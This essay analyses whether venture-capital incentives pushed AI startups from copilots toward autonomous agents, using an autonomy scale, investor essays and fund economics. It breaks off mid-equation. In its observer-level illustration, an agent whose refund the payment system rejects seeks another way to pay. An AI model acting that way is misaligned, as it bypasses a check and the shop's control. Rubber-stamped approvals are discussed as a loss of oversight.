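# How venture incentives shaped the autonomy of AI agent products

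## The question and what would answer it

An AI agent is a language-model system that plans steps and uses software tools, such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment system, to complete a task. An assistant, or "copilot", helps a person who directs the work, checks it and is responsible for the result. Between 2022 and 2026, many AI startups moved from selling assistants to selling agents that they said would do the whole job.

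Venture capital firms funded much of this work, and some of their partners argued publicly that AI companies could win the money businesses now spend on wages and outside services, which is far more than they spend on software. This argument is the replacement thesis. A startup that accepts it has a reason to remove the person from the product, because a customer that still needs an accountant will keep spending that money on the accountant's salary. How far did the thesis cause the move towards autonomy? Buyers and users may have wanted more autonomy anyway. Models also improved, and their developers began to offer much of what assistants did. Because all of this happened at once, quotations from investors cannot answer the question.

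### A scale of autonomy, applied to a refund

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without involvement from its user, the person or system making the request. It distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs on tests, and from agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, adopts the distinction between autonomy and capability and adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

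Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, and that developers can choose different levels of autonomy with the same model and tools. If so, better models alone don't explain how autonomous agent products are, and developers may have had commercial reasons for the levels they chose.

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later case. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a research report on the economics of generative AI, but a refund request is closer to what startups sell.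 Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop writes to ask for a refund because a pair arrived damaged. The user here is the support worker who receives the message, not the customer.

When the worker is the operator, she handles the case and calls on the software for help. She looks up the order, asks for a summary of the returns policy and perhaps accepts a suggested reply. The software pays out money only if she tells it to. Feng and colleagues cite Microsoft Copilot as a product whose name suits this level.

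When the worker is a collaborator, she and the agent divide the job. The agent drafts a plan to check the delivery record, examine the customer's photograph, work out the amount and write the reply. She edits the plan, chooses to examine the photograph herself and leaves the rest to the agent. She can watch its progress and take over at any time. The classification puts OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, at this level, despite its name.

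When she is a consultant, the agent runs the case instead of her and asks for her expertise and preferences, such as whether a scuff counts as damage or wear, or whether the shop would rather offer a regular customer an exchange. She can pause the agent and ask for changes, but the product may not let her take over the case or edit the reply herself.

The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs her approval, such as a refund above $100. A handoff is the point at which the agent passes the case to her. Her oversight largely depends on whether the agent can tell which cases are consequential. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, web edition) lists that as an open problem, along with rubber-stamping. A worker who approves two hundred refunds a day may stop reading them. The product then still has an approval button,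 but it no longer has human oversight in the sense of a person's practical ability to see what the agent does, approve or stop it, and correct the result.

An observer can read the log. The agent decides on the refund, pays it and replies to the customer, and if the payment system rejects the refund, the agent looks for another way to pay it. The observer's only control is an emergency switch that stops all of the agent's activity, so she can't step in for one customer without stopping everything else. The paper says the risks of this level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as closed simulations, where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

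The model could be identical in all five versions of the shoe shop.

### Marketed and operating autonomy

A seller's description of a product may not match how it runs. Marketed autonomy is how much of the work the seller says happens without a person; operating autonomy is how much actually does, counting people on both the customer's side and the seller's. A vendor might advertise a refund agent with no human involved, and the shop's staff might never touch a case, while contractors the shop doesn't see are paid by the vendor to check every refund before it goes out. The product looks to the shop like the observer level, but with the contractors included it runs at the approver level. A customer can also create a gap between marketed and operating autonomy by buying an "autonomous" agent and then switching on approval for everything. The automation rate, the share of tasks completed with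 no human work, would reveal the gap in both cases, as long as the count includes the vendor's own people.

Researchers can also rely on how companies present their products. The Knight First Amendment Institute edition of the paper assigns its example products to levels based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025, which are evidence of what companies chose to show. The paper proposes an "assisted evaluation" to check a claimed level. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as observer-level. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, then advice, then closer collaboration, in successive rounds, until the agent passes. The agent's level is the one that matches the least involvement it needs to pass.

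That procedure is a sketch, and its result depends heavily on the threshold chosen. An agent that settles 90 of 100 refund cases correctly by itself is fully autonomous if the threshold is 85 percent but needs a person if it is 95 percent. A shop might reasonably want 99 percent. A seller who never states a threshold can describe the same agent either way. Reliability, which is how consistently an agent completes a task correctly over repeated attempts, also matters, and a demonstration shows only that the agent can complete the task correctly once.

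The user and the buyer can also want different things. The support worker might welcome an agent that handles the dull cases and leaves her the unusual ones, while her employer, who pays for it, may be comparing its price with the cost of her job. Sequoia's *Services*, an essay by a partner at the venture firm, contrasts copilots with "autopilots" that sell the finished work. In its examples, the legal startup Harvey sells to law firms, so the professionals are the customers. WithCoverage bypasses insurance brokers by selling insurance services directly to a company's chief financial officer, so it doesn't need brokers to approve of automating their work. Surveys of professionals therefore measure only part of the demand for autonomy.

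### What a venture fund does

A venture fund pools money from pension funds, university endowments, wealthy families and other investors, buys shares in young companies, and returns the proceeds when those companies list on a stock exchange or are bought. NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), the annual handbook of the American industry's trade association, sets out the usual terms. The fund lasts ten years, with optional extensions of a year or two. The firm that runs it typically charges 2 percent of the money investors have committed each year and keeps 20 percent of the profits above an agreed minimum.

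Companies raise venture money in stages. A seed round pays for a first product, a Series A follows some evidence of customer demand, and later rounds pay for expansion. Each round sets a new price for the company, so founders have to keep persuading investors. Investors look at the team, the technology, early sales and the size of the market the company might reach.

Market size matters so much because a few large wins produce most of a fund's returns. In a typical successful fund, according to NVCA, the best one to three investments may return more than all the others together. In research on early-stage portfolios, roughly 34 percent of investments were total losses. A sound small business adds little to a venture fund's returns. The yearbook quotes Rohit Mittal, a founder who also invests, on startups that build a real product, reach 300,000 to 500,000 in annual recurring revenue (a yearly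 projection of subscription income), and then find that "VCs stopped caring". A founder selling refund software can describe a much bigger possible win by defining the market as the payroll of every support department instead of their software budget.

None of this requires investors to believe that AI will replace workers. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), whose members would profit if it did, writes that AI currently works best when it augments human talents.

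### From copilots to autopilots

In June 2022, the code-hosting company GitHub opened Copilot to all developers for $10 a month, as an "AI pair programmer" that suggests code in the editor (GitHub, 2022). Other companies adopted the copilot name in 2023 for office software and other products. Startups selling "digital workers" followed in 2024, when Cognition also introduced Devin as an AI software engineer. By mid-2025, Feng and colleagues cited Devin, Google's Deep Research and OpenAI's Operator as releases that had fed a pervasive excitement about autonomous agents. AI took 65 percent of American venture dollars that year, by NVCA's count. The Sequoia essay, which *Vertical AI Isn't Software Anymore* (deltaconfidence, 2026) dates to March 2026, predicted that many copilot companies would try to become autopilots that year. Although Sequoia, as an investor, had every reason to prefer autopilots,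 its essay also described the fastest-growing AI companies of 2025, the year of the agent boom, as copilots.

### Five explanations

Investors' expectations are one possible explanation for the autonomy of AI agent products. Founders who need another funding round will pitch the product investors value most, and then they have to build it, or at least advertise it.

Buyers could have produced much the same result without any venture fund. A shop that spends heavily on a support department or an outside call centre wants a cheaper supplier, no matter who finances that supplier.

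Users have a different motive for wanting autonomy. A worker who has approved fifty correct refunds in a row would like the software to stop interrupting her. If this motive is the main cause of greater autonomy, products should become more autonomous after they are sold, as users loosen the settings for particular tasks, without anyone necessarily losing a job.

Better models also matter, because an approval step that is worth the worker's time when it catches an error in every fifth case may not be when it catches one in every five hundredth. Increases in autonomy should then follow improvements in the models fairly closely, whoever owns the company. But if Feng and colleagues are right that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, better models make a higher level of autonomy feasible but don't explain why a company chose it.

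The last explanation is competition from the model developers. Sequoia describes founders who fear that the next version of Claude, Anthropic's model, will turn their product into a feature. A startup whose product completes refunds still has something to sell after a general-purpose chatbot learns to draft the replies. It might therefore move from drafting replies to completing refunds only to survive, and not to win money from wage budgets.

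These causes overlap, and investor pressure may reflect the others. An investor who expects AI companies to earn money now spent on wages is partly forecasting what buyers will pay for. If the forecast is right, investor pressure and buyer demand lead to the same product. Investor pressure is easier to distinguish from the other causes when a company claims more autonomy than its customers use or its model can support.

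### What investor pressure would leave behind

If investors' expectations drove the move toward autonomy, companies should claim more autonomy than their products' measured reliability supports, because a fund invests today in a market that the product may reach only years later. Such a gap would be good evidence that model quality alone did not determine the claims. It would be weaker evidence that investors were responsible, because advertisers exaggerated long before venture funds existed, and buyers eager to cut payroll reward the same exaggeration.

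If venture incentives pushed companies toward autonomy, their fundraising material should also promise more of it than their customer documents do. Founders use pitches and funding announcements to describe how large the company could become, while contracts and setup guides have to specify when the agent will hand a case over and who is responsible if it refunds the wrong person. Buyer demand doesn't obviously explain why the stronger claims would appear in front of investors, so this comparison is better evidence than a gap in reliability. Some difference would turn up in any industry, since pitches are about the future and contracts carry legal risk. A fair test has to compare statements about the same product at the same date, which is hard because many pitch documents never become public.

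Finally, venture-funded companies should make stronger claims for their products than comparable companies that took no venture money, such as those that grew on their own revenue. This comparison comes closest to isolating the investors' effect, but it is also the hardest to carry out. Comparable companies may be scarce in a field that has attracted so much venture money. Investors also choose whom to fund, and if they prefer founders who already mean to replace workers, funded companies will make bolder claims even without pressure from investors. Following a single company through a funding round would partly address this selection problem. If its claims grew stronger while its model and customers stayed the same, the founders' original ambitions would be a less convincing explanation.

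## What investors wrote about replacing labor

Julien Bek, a partner at Sequoia, wrote the *Services* essay, which contrasts copilots with autopilots. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026) summarizes his appearance on March 9, 2026, where he made the same argument. He expects the next trillion-dollar company to be a software business that customers experience as a services firm.

### The argument in Sequoia's essay

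A company might pay $10,000 a year for QuickBooks accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books. A startup that sells better software competes for the $10,000. In Bek's Sequoia essay, the winning company closes the customer's books itself and competes for the $120,000. Customers have little reason to switch unless it charges less than the accountant, but even at half the price it would earn $60,000 a year, six times what QuickBooks costs. Bek writes that six dollars are spent on services for every dollar spent on software, but he doesn't show how he reached that ratio.

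Bek argues that how much of that money AI can capture depends on the mix of "intelligence" and "judgement" in a job. Intelligence covers work that follows rules, however complicated, such as turning a specification into code and testing it. Judgment takes experience and taste, as in deciding which feature to build next. Bek considers medical billing almost pure intelligence, because the job is to translate doctors' notes into codes from a standard set of about 70,000. He expects autopilots to succeed first in fields like this, and to learn judgment later from the data they collect.

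Bek advises founders to start with work that companies already outsource. A company that outsources a task has accepted that outsiders can do it, has a budget for it, and is used to buying a result. Crosby, a legal startup, began with non-disclosure agreements, which most companies already send to outside lawyers. The shoe shop could replace an outside call centre with an agent by changing suppliers, but replacing its own support staff would mean reorganizing the business. Bek recommends expanding to employees' work later, and he counts all labor spending in a category, in-house and outsourced, as the eventual market.

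He then estimates the market size of ten categories, from $20–25 billion for transactional legal work to $300–400 billion for management consulting. The estimates are rough, and he ranks them inconsistently. He calls insurance brokerage, at $140–200 billion, the largest dollar market on the list, although his figure for consulting is about twice as high. He also calls recruitment the largest services market. He concedes that consulting is mostly judgment and names no startup for it.

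Some of this money wouldn't come from replacing anyone. Bek writes that the United States has lost roughly 340,000 accountants in five years while demand for them grew, so an accounting agent may fill a vacancy. In procurement, he says, most large companies negotiate seriously with only their top 20 percent of suppliers, because paying people to handle the rest isn't worth it. An agent that negotiated with the others would do work that nobody does now.

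Bek writes that copilots came first because models were, until recently, still developing intelligence and judgment, so it made sense to give the tool to a professional who decided how to use it and took responsibility for the output. This explanation has little to do with investors. Companies were already spending far more on accountants than on accounting software in 2023, so if a large wage budget were enough to produce autopilots, founders would have built them then. Improvements in models therefore explain the timing better than the replacement thesis does. Bek points to the wage budget to explain why a company would build an autopilot rather than a better copilot.

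He also gives founders a defensive reason to sell finished work. The next version of Claude may make their tool redundant, but a better model makes a service faster and cheaper to provide. A founder who followed this advice out of fear of Anthropic would build much the same autopilot as one who wanted the money companies spend on accountants' salaries. The essay is good evidence that a prominent investor wanted autopilots, but it supports the capability and platform explanations at least as well as the investor-pressure explanation.

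### Earlier versions of the thesis

Foundation Capital, a venture firm, published the idea before Bek did. Its *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* appeared around April 2024, judging by a follow-up published on October 31 that refers back six months, Chen and Gupta's *A System of Agents brings Service-as-Software to life* (2024). The firm also used QuickBooks as an example, describing a company that stops selling the program and instead sells tax services performed by an AI accountant. Responsibility for the result then shifts from the customer to the seller.

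Foundation Capital valued the opportunity at $4.6 trillion, a figure it later put in a headline. Half of it is worldwide salaries for sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources. The other $2.3 trillion is for outsourced services and matches the research firm Gartner's 2028 forecast for IT services. Gartner's estimate for 2024 was $1.5 trillion, so about $800 billion of the total was growth that had not yet happened.

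In August 2024, Rampell, of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote in *Input Coffee, Output Code* that software was becoming labor. He used the example of Zendesk, which charges customer support departments for each employee who uses its software. If the software answers customers itself, the department needs fewer employees and Zendesk loses revenue, unless it charges for what he calls "quasi humans" that "replace or augment" the staff. Rampell didn't expect white-collar work to end, but he thought AI would be useful where demand comes in bursts, as when an airline suddenly needs thousands of trained support workers after a computer failure.

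Later that year, Sequoia's *Generative AI's Act o1* compared the $350 billion opportunity in cloud software with a services market in the trillions. Sequoia credited the shift toward services to models that could reason, above all OpenAI's o1. It also described how companies could reach autonomy by launching an agent as a copilot, with a person checking its work, and using that experience to earn the chance to run it unsupervised. Sierra, which sells customer-support agents, had an advantage because its agent could pass difficult cases to a human.

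The same essay gives a reason for pursuing wages that none of the five explanations fully covers. Sequoia's investors had asked whether AI would destroy the cloud companies in its portfolio. The firm's first answer was no, because established software companies already had the customers and could use the same models as any startup. It told startups to look for "automatable pools of work" instead of trying to replace those companies, though it admitted it was less sure than before. By this reasoning, wage budgets were attractive partly because software budgets were already going to established companies.

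Y Combinator, which funds very young startups in batches, publishes lists of ideas it would like to see. The newsletter Confluence VC reproduced entries from the summer 2025 list, including a request for "full-stack" AI companies. Y Combinator said that most people who believe language models can automate much of legal work would build an agent and sell it to law firms. It suggested instead starting a law firm, staffing it with agents and competing with the existing firms.

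In Foundation Capital's *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity*, published in July 2025, Garg and Gupta (2025) counted thousands of startups launched in the previous 18 months, "each pitching an intelligent agent to replace human workers". This is more direct evidence of founders' behavior than a market estimate, because it is an investor's report of what founders were telling investors. It doesn't show whether founders got the idea from investors or the reverse. The 18 months began in January 2024, a few months before Foundation Capital published its first essay on the subject. Founders may have heard the argument privately before that essay, or investors may have been describing pitches they had already received.

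In October 2025, Emily Man, a partner at the venture firm Primary, described "selling work" as access to a new pool of budget. In *AI agents need systems of work, not record*, Man (2025) listed what the winning companies would replace: existing software spending, which was "not sufficient on its own", then outsourced services, then the customer's white-collar employees. She called this last category "the holy grail".

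Sebastian Duesterhoeft, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, told the Financial Times that AI "captures labour spend" and at some point takes over human workflows from end to end. The Decoder's *Investors believe AI will replace labor costs instead of just software* connects his reasoning to a funding round that valued Anthropic at $350 billion. This is a rare link between the thesis and a specific investment, but Anthropic develops models, so the round can't show that investors pushed a startup selling a support agent or an accounting product to remove its human reviewers.

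### How large is the prize?

Two more firms supply figures of their own. a16z's *Vertical SaaS Now with AI Inside* compares American software spending with the country's entire wage bill in 2022. Madrona's *Service as Software*, which calls labor the biggest opportunity for AI, says that companies spend hundreds of dollars on wages for each dollar of software. The comparisons vary widely:

| Source | Software spending | Labor or services spending | Labor or services per $1 of software |
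|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2026 | not given | services | $6 |
| Foundation Capital, 2025 | $200 billion | $4.6 trillion, selected salaries and outsourced services | $23 |
| a16z, data for 2022 | $313 billion, US | $10.5 trillion, all US labor | about $34 |
| Madrona | $900 billion | tens of trillions, all labor | "hundreds", though its totals give tens |

The ratios differ mostly because the firms count different things. Sequoia's covers services, while a16z's includes the wages of every American worker, many of whom do physical work that a language-model agent can't do. None of the ratios predicts what an AI company will earn, because the customer keeps part of any saving. In a16z's example, Mindbody sells software to fitness studios for about $6,000 a year. If the software saves a studio one worker's $60,000 wage and Mindbody keeps 10 percent of that, its revenue from the studio doubles.

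The thesis depends on the size of that share. If agents took over all the work in Foundation Capital's $4.6 trillion figure and sellers kept 10 percent, they would earn $460 billion a year, more than twice the $200 billion software market. At 3 percent they would earn $138 billion, less than software companies already earn. The newsletter writer Linas, criticizing Bek's essay, claims that companies spend only three cents on AI for each dollar they stop spending on people. That number needs independent support. But competition between sellers of similar agents would push prices down, and Garg and Gupta complain that nearly every AI product now looks the same.

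A smaller prize could still matter to a venture fund if it made a market worth entering. Rampell writes that charging per user had kept many software markets too small for a "large outcome". In some professions, wages are the main cost, and the only software workers need may be Excel and Word. Man makes the same point more directly, writing that agents that replace expensive white-collar work can make niche markets "venture-scale". A buyer has no reason to care whether its supplier's market is large enough for a venture fund. Of the reasons in these essays, this one is the hardest to attribute to buyers, users or better models, which makes it the best textual evidence for an influence specific to venture capital.

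A larger market doesn't always require an unsupervised product. Man's investment criteria include a product that captures a whole workflow and learns from its results. A support agent that asked a worker to approve every refund could meet that condition, and it would learn partly from the worker's corrections. She also wanted to fund software for a workforce of people and agents.

### Doubts among investors

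In December 2024, three venture investors on a panel at a Fortune conference were much more cautious. Leigh Marie Braswell of Kleiner Perkins said "agents don't work", though her full claim was that they could speed people up but weren't yet reliable for the vast majority of uses and needed a human in the loop for nearly all of them (Mathews, *Why Kleiner Perkins’s Leigh Marie Braswell says AI agents ‘don’t work’*, 2024). She compared them to self-driving cars, which were on the streets but often still needed people to intervene.

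Rebecca Kaden of Union Square Ventures said agents might be consistent 80 or 90 percent of the time, and that investors were underestimating how far they still had to go. Sarah Guo, founder of the firm Conviction, disagreed with Braswell and thought agents did work. She didn't think they were replacing jobs yet, because most jobs are complicated and an agent needs many guardrails and tests to function in a real setting.

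The panel's remarks apply to the agents of late 2024, and the disagreement is about when agents will replace workers. According to Mathews, all three seemed to agree that agents would eventually replace human jobs. A venture fund lasts ten years, so an investor who expects this to happen in five can still back a company preparing for it. But the remarks also show that a founder who wanted to keep a person involved in the product's work in 2024 could have found investors who thought that was necessary.

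Foundation Capital reported in 2025 that customers had also become skeptical and wanted to see an agent work on their own data before they signed. Claiming to automate a whole job made the sale harder, because customers then expected the agent to handle every exception a person would face. A procurement agent, for example, had to deal with vendor disputes and emergency purchases. Trials on customers' data took so many engineering hours that the firm described a "cost of sale crisis".

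If claims of full replacement made products harder to sell, founders may have been making them partly for investors. This inference is uncertain, because customers who doubted that the agents would work didn't necessarily prefer an assistant. They could have wanted a cheaper support department and still demanded proof that the agents worked.

By 2026, one a16z investor was recommending products that include several human approvals. In *Avoiding Death on the Yellow Brick Road*, Schmidt (2026) answers founders who fear that OpenAI and Anthropic will leave nothing for startups to build. He advises startups to leave the "yellow brick road", his name for the general products that model developers are already making, and take on complicated work in a single industry, where a case passes through several old computer systems and needs different people's approval at different stages. Aman Gour, who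 runs the insurance startup FurtherAI, describes his product at Schmidt's invitation. Gour rejects the idea of an agent that reasons from scratch every time, and he keeps a person in the loop for decisions "where accountability matters".

Schmidt and Bek recommend different designs in response to competition from model developers. Bek tells founders to escape it by selling finished work. Schmidt tells them to build the system that a customer's work runs through, including its approvals. Competition from model developers therefore doesn't by itself push a product toward the observer level, where a person can only watch and stop the agent. Schmidt still targets the wage budget, writing that such systems "replace real headcount" and that their sellers charge accordingly. A company that uses one can employ fewer insurance clerks and still require a person to sign every policy.

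*The Great Displacement*, UBS's account of a summit with venture investors, concludes mainly that AI is moving from tool to worker. But it also describes software developers becoming supervisors who guide and check the agents.

None of these essays includes a founder's account of an investor asking for a pitch about replacing workers, which would be more direct evidence of pressure than anything they do contain. Garg and Gupta report pitches of this kind without saying why founders chose them, and Gour, writing on an investor's website, advertises human judgment as part of his product.

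### The comparison with patents

Venture incentives would be a weaker explanation for autonomous products if inventors without venture money also preferred replacing people to assisting them. Constantinides and Quercia seem to provide evidence of this in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025). They argue that automation dominates augmentation in AI patents, and partly blame rewards for cutting labor costs in the short term. They describe an analysis of 24,758 patents that sorted inventions by whether they emphasized automating tasks or involving people, but the two earlier papers they cite for it, which they wrote with colleagues, measured something else.

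In *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) used software to compare descriptions of job tasks with the text of American AI patents from 2015 to 2022. They matched each task with its most similar patent and counted the task as one that AI might affect if the similarity was in the top tenth. Cardiovascular technologists ranked first, with 16 of their 25 tasks above the cutoff.

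A close match in wording between a task and a patent doesn't show whether the machine does the task or helps a person do it. The method matched orthodontists' treatment planning with a patent for "therapy planning support", which sounds like a tool for assisting orthodontists. It also matched factory workers' task of changing machine programs with a patent for recording network settings on a blockchain. Septiandri and colleagues conclude that AI augments some of the affected occupations instead of replacing them, including neurologists, software engineers and air traffic controllers.

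The other paper, *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Kim, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), sorts 3,237 patents by how later inventors cited them. Suppose 60 later patents cite only a given patent, 20 cite both it and the older patents it built on, and 20 cite only the older ones. The patent's disruption score is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. A high score means later inventors treated the patent as a new starting point. The score doesn't measure whether the invention replaces workers.

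Kim and colleagues then looked at the tasks that resembled each kind of patent. Patents with low scores matched predictable tasks and tasks that people do alone far more often than chance. Patents with high scores matched mental tasks, and had only a weak tendency to match tasks done alone. Constantinides and Quercia interpret this pattern as favoring replacement over collaboration. But their "collaborative" tasks are those that people do with other people, so writing code alone counts as an individual task even though GitHub's Copilot was an assistant for it.

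Constantinides and Quercia don't break the patents down by owner either, so their figures can't distinguish venture-backed startups from large corporations or universities. Kim and colleagues had to leave out patents from 2020 onward because later inventors had not had time to cite them, so their data end before startups began selling language-model agents. It is plausible that companies of every kind want to cut labor costs, which would weaken the case against venture capital in particular, but these patents don't establish it.

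### Essays written to attract founders

Bek ends his essay by inviting anyone building an autopilot to email him. Foundation Capital, Man and Schmidt close with similar invitations. These essays are partly advertisements that tell founders what kind of pitch will interest each firm. They also promote companies their firms have already invested in. Foundation Capital, for example, illustrates its thesis with its investments in a sales agent and a virtual security analyst.

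Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups* (2020) told readers not to start a company just because an idea was on the list, which existed mostly to encourage people already working in those areas to apply. If founders followed that advice, the 2025 request for AI law firms would have changed who applied to Y Combinator more than what anyone built. An investor's essay also doesn't commit the whole firm to its views. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, attaches a notice to its posts saying that the views are the individual author's and that nobody should rely on them when evaluating an investment.

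The essays are also an unreliable guide to how the products worked. In 2024, Sequoia listed Harvey as an "AI lawyer" among new companies that sell work instead of software. In 2025, Foundation Capital reported that law firms were paying Harvey roughly $1,000 a year for each of their lawyers. In 2026, Bek gave Harvey as an example of a copilot, but added that it was moving quickly toward autopilot. A reader who relied on the 2024 label would have thought Harvey replaced lawyers, when its customers were buying it for the lawyers they employed.

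## Why a fund might prefer replacement: the economic theory

A venture partner may praise the replacement of workers because he believes in it, because it attracts founders, or both. Economic theory can help identify a financial motive whether or not he is sincere. If a fund earns more when its companies try to replace workers, its partners have a motive to push for that. But this motive explains less of a company's choice if a founder with no venture money would choose the same thing.

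### A few companies make most of the money

Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, gave a16z records from hundreds of them going back to 1985. About 6 percent of the investments produced about 60 percent of the returns. Other data are similarly lopsided. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports that almost two thirds of financings in the previous decade lost money, while fewer than 4 percent returned ten times the investment or more. *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), by the PitchBook analyst Kyle Stanford, estimates that around 80 percent of venture investments return no more than the original sum.

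With returns like these, a small chance of an enormous win can be worth more to a fund than a better chance of a large one. Suppose a founder can build either an assistant for support workers or an agent that replaces the support department. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The assistant has a 10 percent chance of making the company worth $1 billion, and the agent has a 3 percent chance of making it worth $6 billion. If the chosen plan fails, the company is worth nothing. A fund that owns 10 percent of the company can expect, on average:

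- from the assistant, 0.10 × 0.10 × $1 billion = $10 million
- from the agent, 0.10 × 0.03 × $6 billion = $18 million

The fund prefers the agent even though it fails 97 times in 100. More generally, suppose the assistant has probability p of succeeding and making the company worth A, and the agent has probability q of succeeding and making it worth R. The fund prefers the agent when q × R > p × A, or equivalently when q > p × A / R. In this example, the agent's chance of success only has to be above 1.67 percent.

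The example assumes that replacing workers offers a larger payoff with a lower chance of success, which doesn't follow from skewed returns alone. If an assistant could make the company worth $6 billion, the same fund would prefer the assistant. The arithmetic gives a fund a reason to prefer large markets, and the replacement thesis adds that the largest markets are wage budgets.

The larger a venture fund is, the more its companies must be worth for it to repay its investors. A 10 percent stake in a company that sells for $1 billion brings in $100 million, which repays all of a $100 million fund but only 2 percent of a $5 billion one. A $10 billion fund that held 10 percent of each of its companies would need them to be worth $100 billion in total just to return its investors' money. According to Stanford, Andreessen Horowitz was preparing a $10 billion fund in late 2025, and Lightspeed had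 recently raised $9 billion. Partners at both firms have argued that AI can capture spending on labor.

Money has also been moving to the largest funds. Foley & Lardner's *What the Q2 2026 PitchBook data means for founders* (2026) reports that funds of $1 billion or more took 68.3 percent of what American venture funds raised in the first half of 2026, up from 36.1 percent the year before. The move to agents was under way by 2024, so this jump could not have started it but may have reinforced it.

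The firm that manages a fund has a further reason to like risk, because it takes 20 percent of the profits without sharing the losses. If a $100 million fund is certain to return $200 million, the managers earn $20 million, ignoring the minimum return that investors usually receive first. If the fund instead has an even chance of returning $400 million or nothing, the average return is still $200 million, but the managers earn $60 million half the time, or $30 million on average. Their investors' average falls from $180 million to $170 million. Managers who want to raise another fund can't gamble this freely, since a total loss would probably end their careers.

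### The founder has only one company

The size of the fund's stake doesn't affect its choice between the assistant and the agent, because it multiplies both payoffs equally. A founder who owned 20 percent of the company and cared only about the average payoff would therefore agree with the fund. But a founder can't spread risk over many companies as the fund does.

In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), Hall and Woodward report that venture-backed entrepreneurs earned an average of $4.4 million. Even so, they calculate that someone with less than $0.7 million and a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two would be better off in a salaried job. The coefficient measures how much a person dislikes gambling with their wealth. At a value of two, economists can represent satisfaction with wealth w as −1/w, which means an extra dollar matters far more to someone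 with little money than to a millionaire.

Applied to the refund startup, this formula reverses the fund's choice. Suppose, again for illustration, that the founder has $500,000 of other wealth and a 20 percent stake. The assistant would pay her $20 million on average and the agent $36 million. With wealth in millions of dollars, her expected satisfaction is:

- with the assistant, 0.10 × (−1/200.5) + 0.90 × (−1/0.5) = −1.80
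- with the agent, 0.03 × (−1/1,200.5) + 0.97 × (−1/0.5) = −1.94

The founder prefers the assistant because she cares most about the chance of ending up with only her $500,000. She would choose the agent only if its chance of success were almost 10 percent or higher, while the fund wants it at anything above 1.67 percent. Between those two figures the fund and the founder disagree, so investor pressure could change the product.

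Real founders are probably bolder than this one. Hall and Woodward conclude that startups attract people who are less averse to risk, have more money, prefer running a company to having a job and are optimistic about their products. A founder confident that her agent would work wouldn't need persuading.

ECGI's *Risk-Seeking Governance*, a summary of a legal theory of venture capital, argues that investors use their role in running startups to persuade cautious founders to pursue high-risk strategies. Investors can make the risk easier to bear by letting a founder sell some shares early, keeping her in her job when the company struggles, or helping her find a soft landing if it fails.

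*Diversification, Risk, and Returns in Venture Capital* (Buchner, Mohamed and Schwienbacher) studies an international sample of funds and finds results consistent with more diversified funds choosing riskier investments, though it acknowledges that other causes may contribute. Its hypothesis is about which companies a fund selects, so the results don't show that investors change founders' plans.

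### The case for fewer failures

Not every investor thinks a fund should chase extreme winners. In Fortune's *For startups, there's more than just hits and misses* (2010), a partner at Union Square Ventures describes working in the middle of the distribution of outcomes from 1990 to 2005, by keeping failures below a third of all deals and earning a decent return on the middle third. This is one successful investor's account, but it shows a venture fund could prosper without betting everything on the largest possible market.

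CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), by the entrepreneurship professor and fund manager Scott Shane, makes the case with a model portfolio of 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, 25 return $1.8 million each, ten return $5 million each, four return $18 million each and one returns $50 million. Shane puts the total at $260 million, but these figures add up to $217 million. His argument still holds with the lower total. Raising the chance of a $50 million winner by a tenth adds only $5 million on average. Rescuing six of the 60 failures, so that each returns $1.8 million, adds $10.8 million. Paying 10 percent less for every stake raises all the returns and adds about $24 million.

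By this reasoning, a fund should keep a person checking refunds if the checks save some of its startups from failure. But Shane compares improvements of 10 percent, and the gain claimed for replacement is much larger. If the best company in his portfolio returned six times as much, it would bring in $300 million, more than the other 99 combined. Whether his advice applies depends on how realistic that multiple is, and investors' estimates of the wage market are too inconsistent to settle the question.

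Investors may not be able to pick the extreme winners. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) analyzed 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. It rebuilt each investor's portfolio 1,000 times, replacing every deal with a random one from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to have very high returns. Even the top-ranked investors did no better than the luckiest would if everyone picked at random. This is compatible with the Horsley Bridge finding that the best funds have more and bigger winners, because luck would produce the same pattern.

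Knicker and colleagues had no company valuations, so they measured success by how much more money a startup raised in its next round than in its last. A startup that raised nothing for three years scored zero, even if it had become profitable and didn't need the money, so their result is more about follow-on funding than final profits. Even if it also holds for profits, funds still have a motive to take risks. A fund that can't tell which of its companies will win can still try to make each possible win bigger, for example by encouraging all of them to pursue wage budgets.

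### Paying for closed cases

A startup that sells finished work can charge for each completed result, a model called outcome pricing. This gives the startup a direct interest in how often its agent hands a case to a person.

Suppose a seller earns $1 for each refund case that its agent closes correctly and nothing when the agent hands the case to a worker. A wrong closure earns no fee and costs the seller L dollars. These prices are illustrative too. If the agent is right with probability p, closing the case earns the seller an average of p × 1 − (1 − p) × L. A handoff earns zero, so closing pays when:

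p > L / (1 + L)

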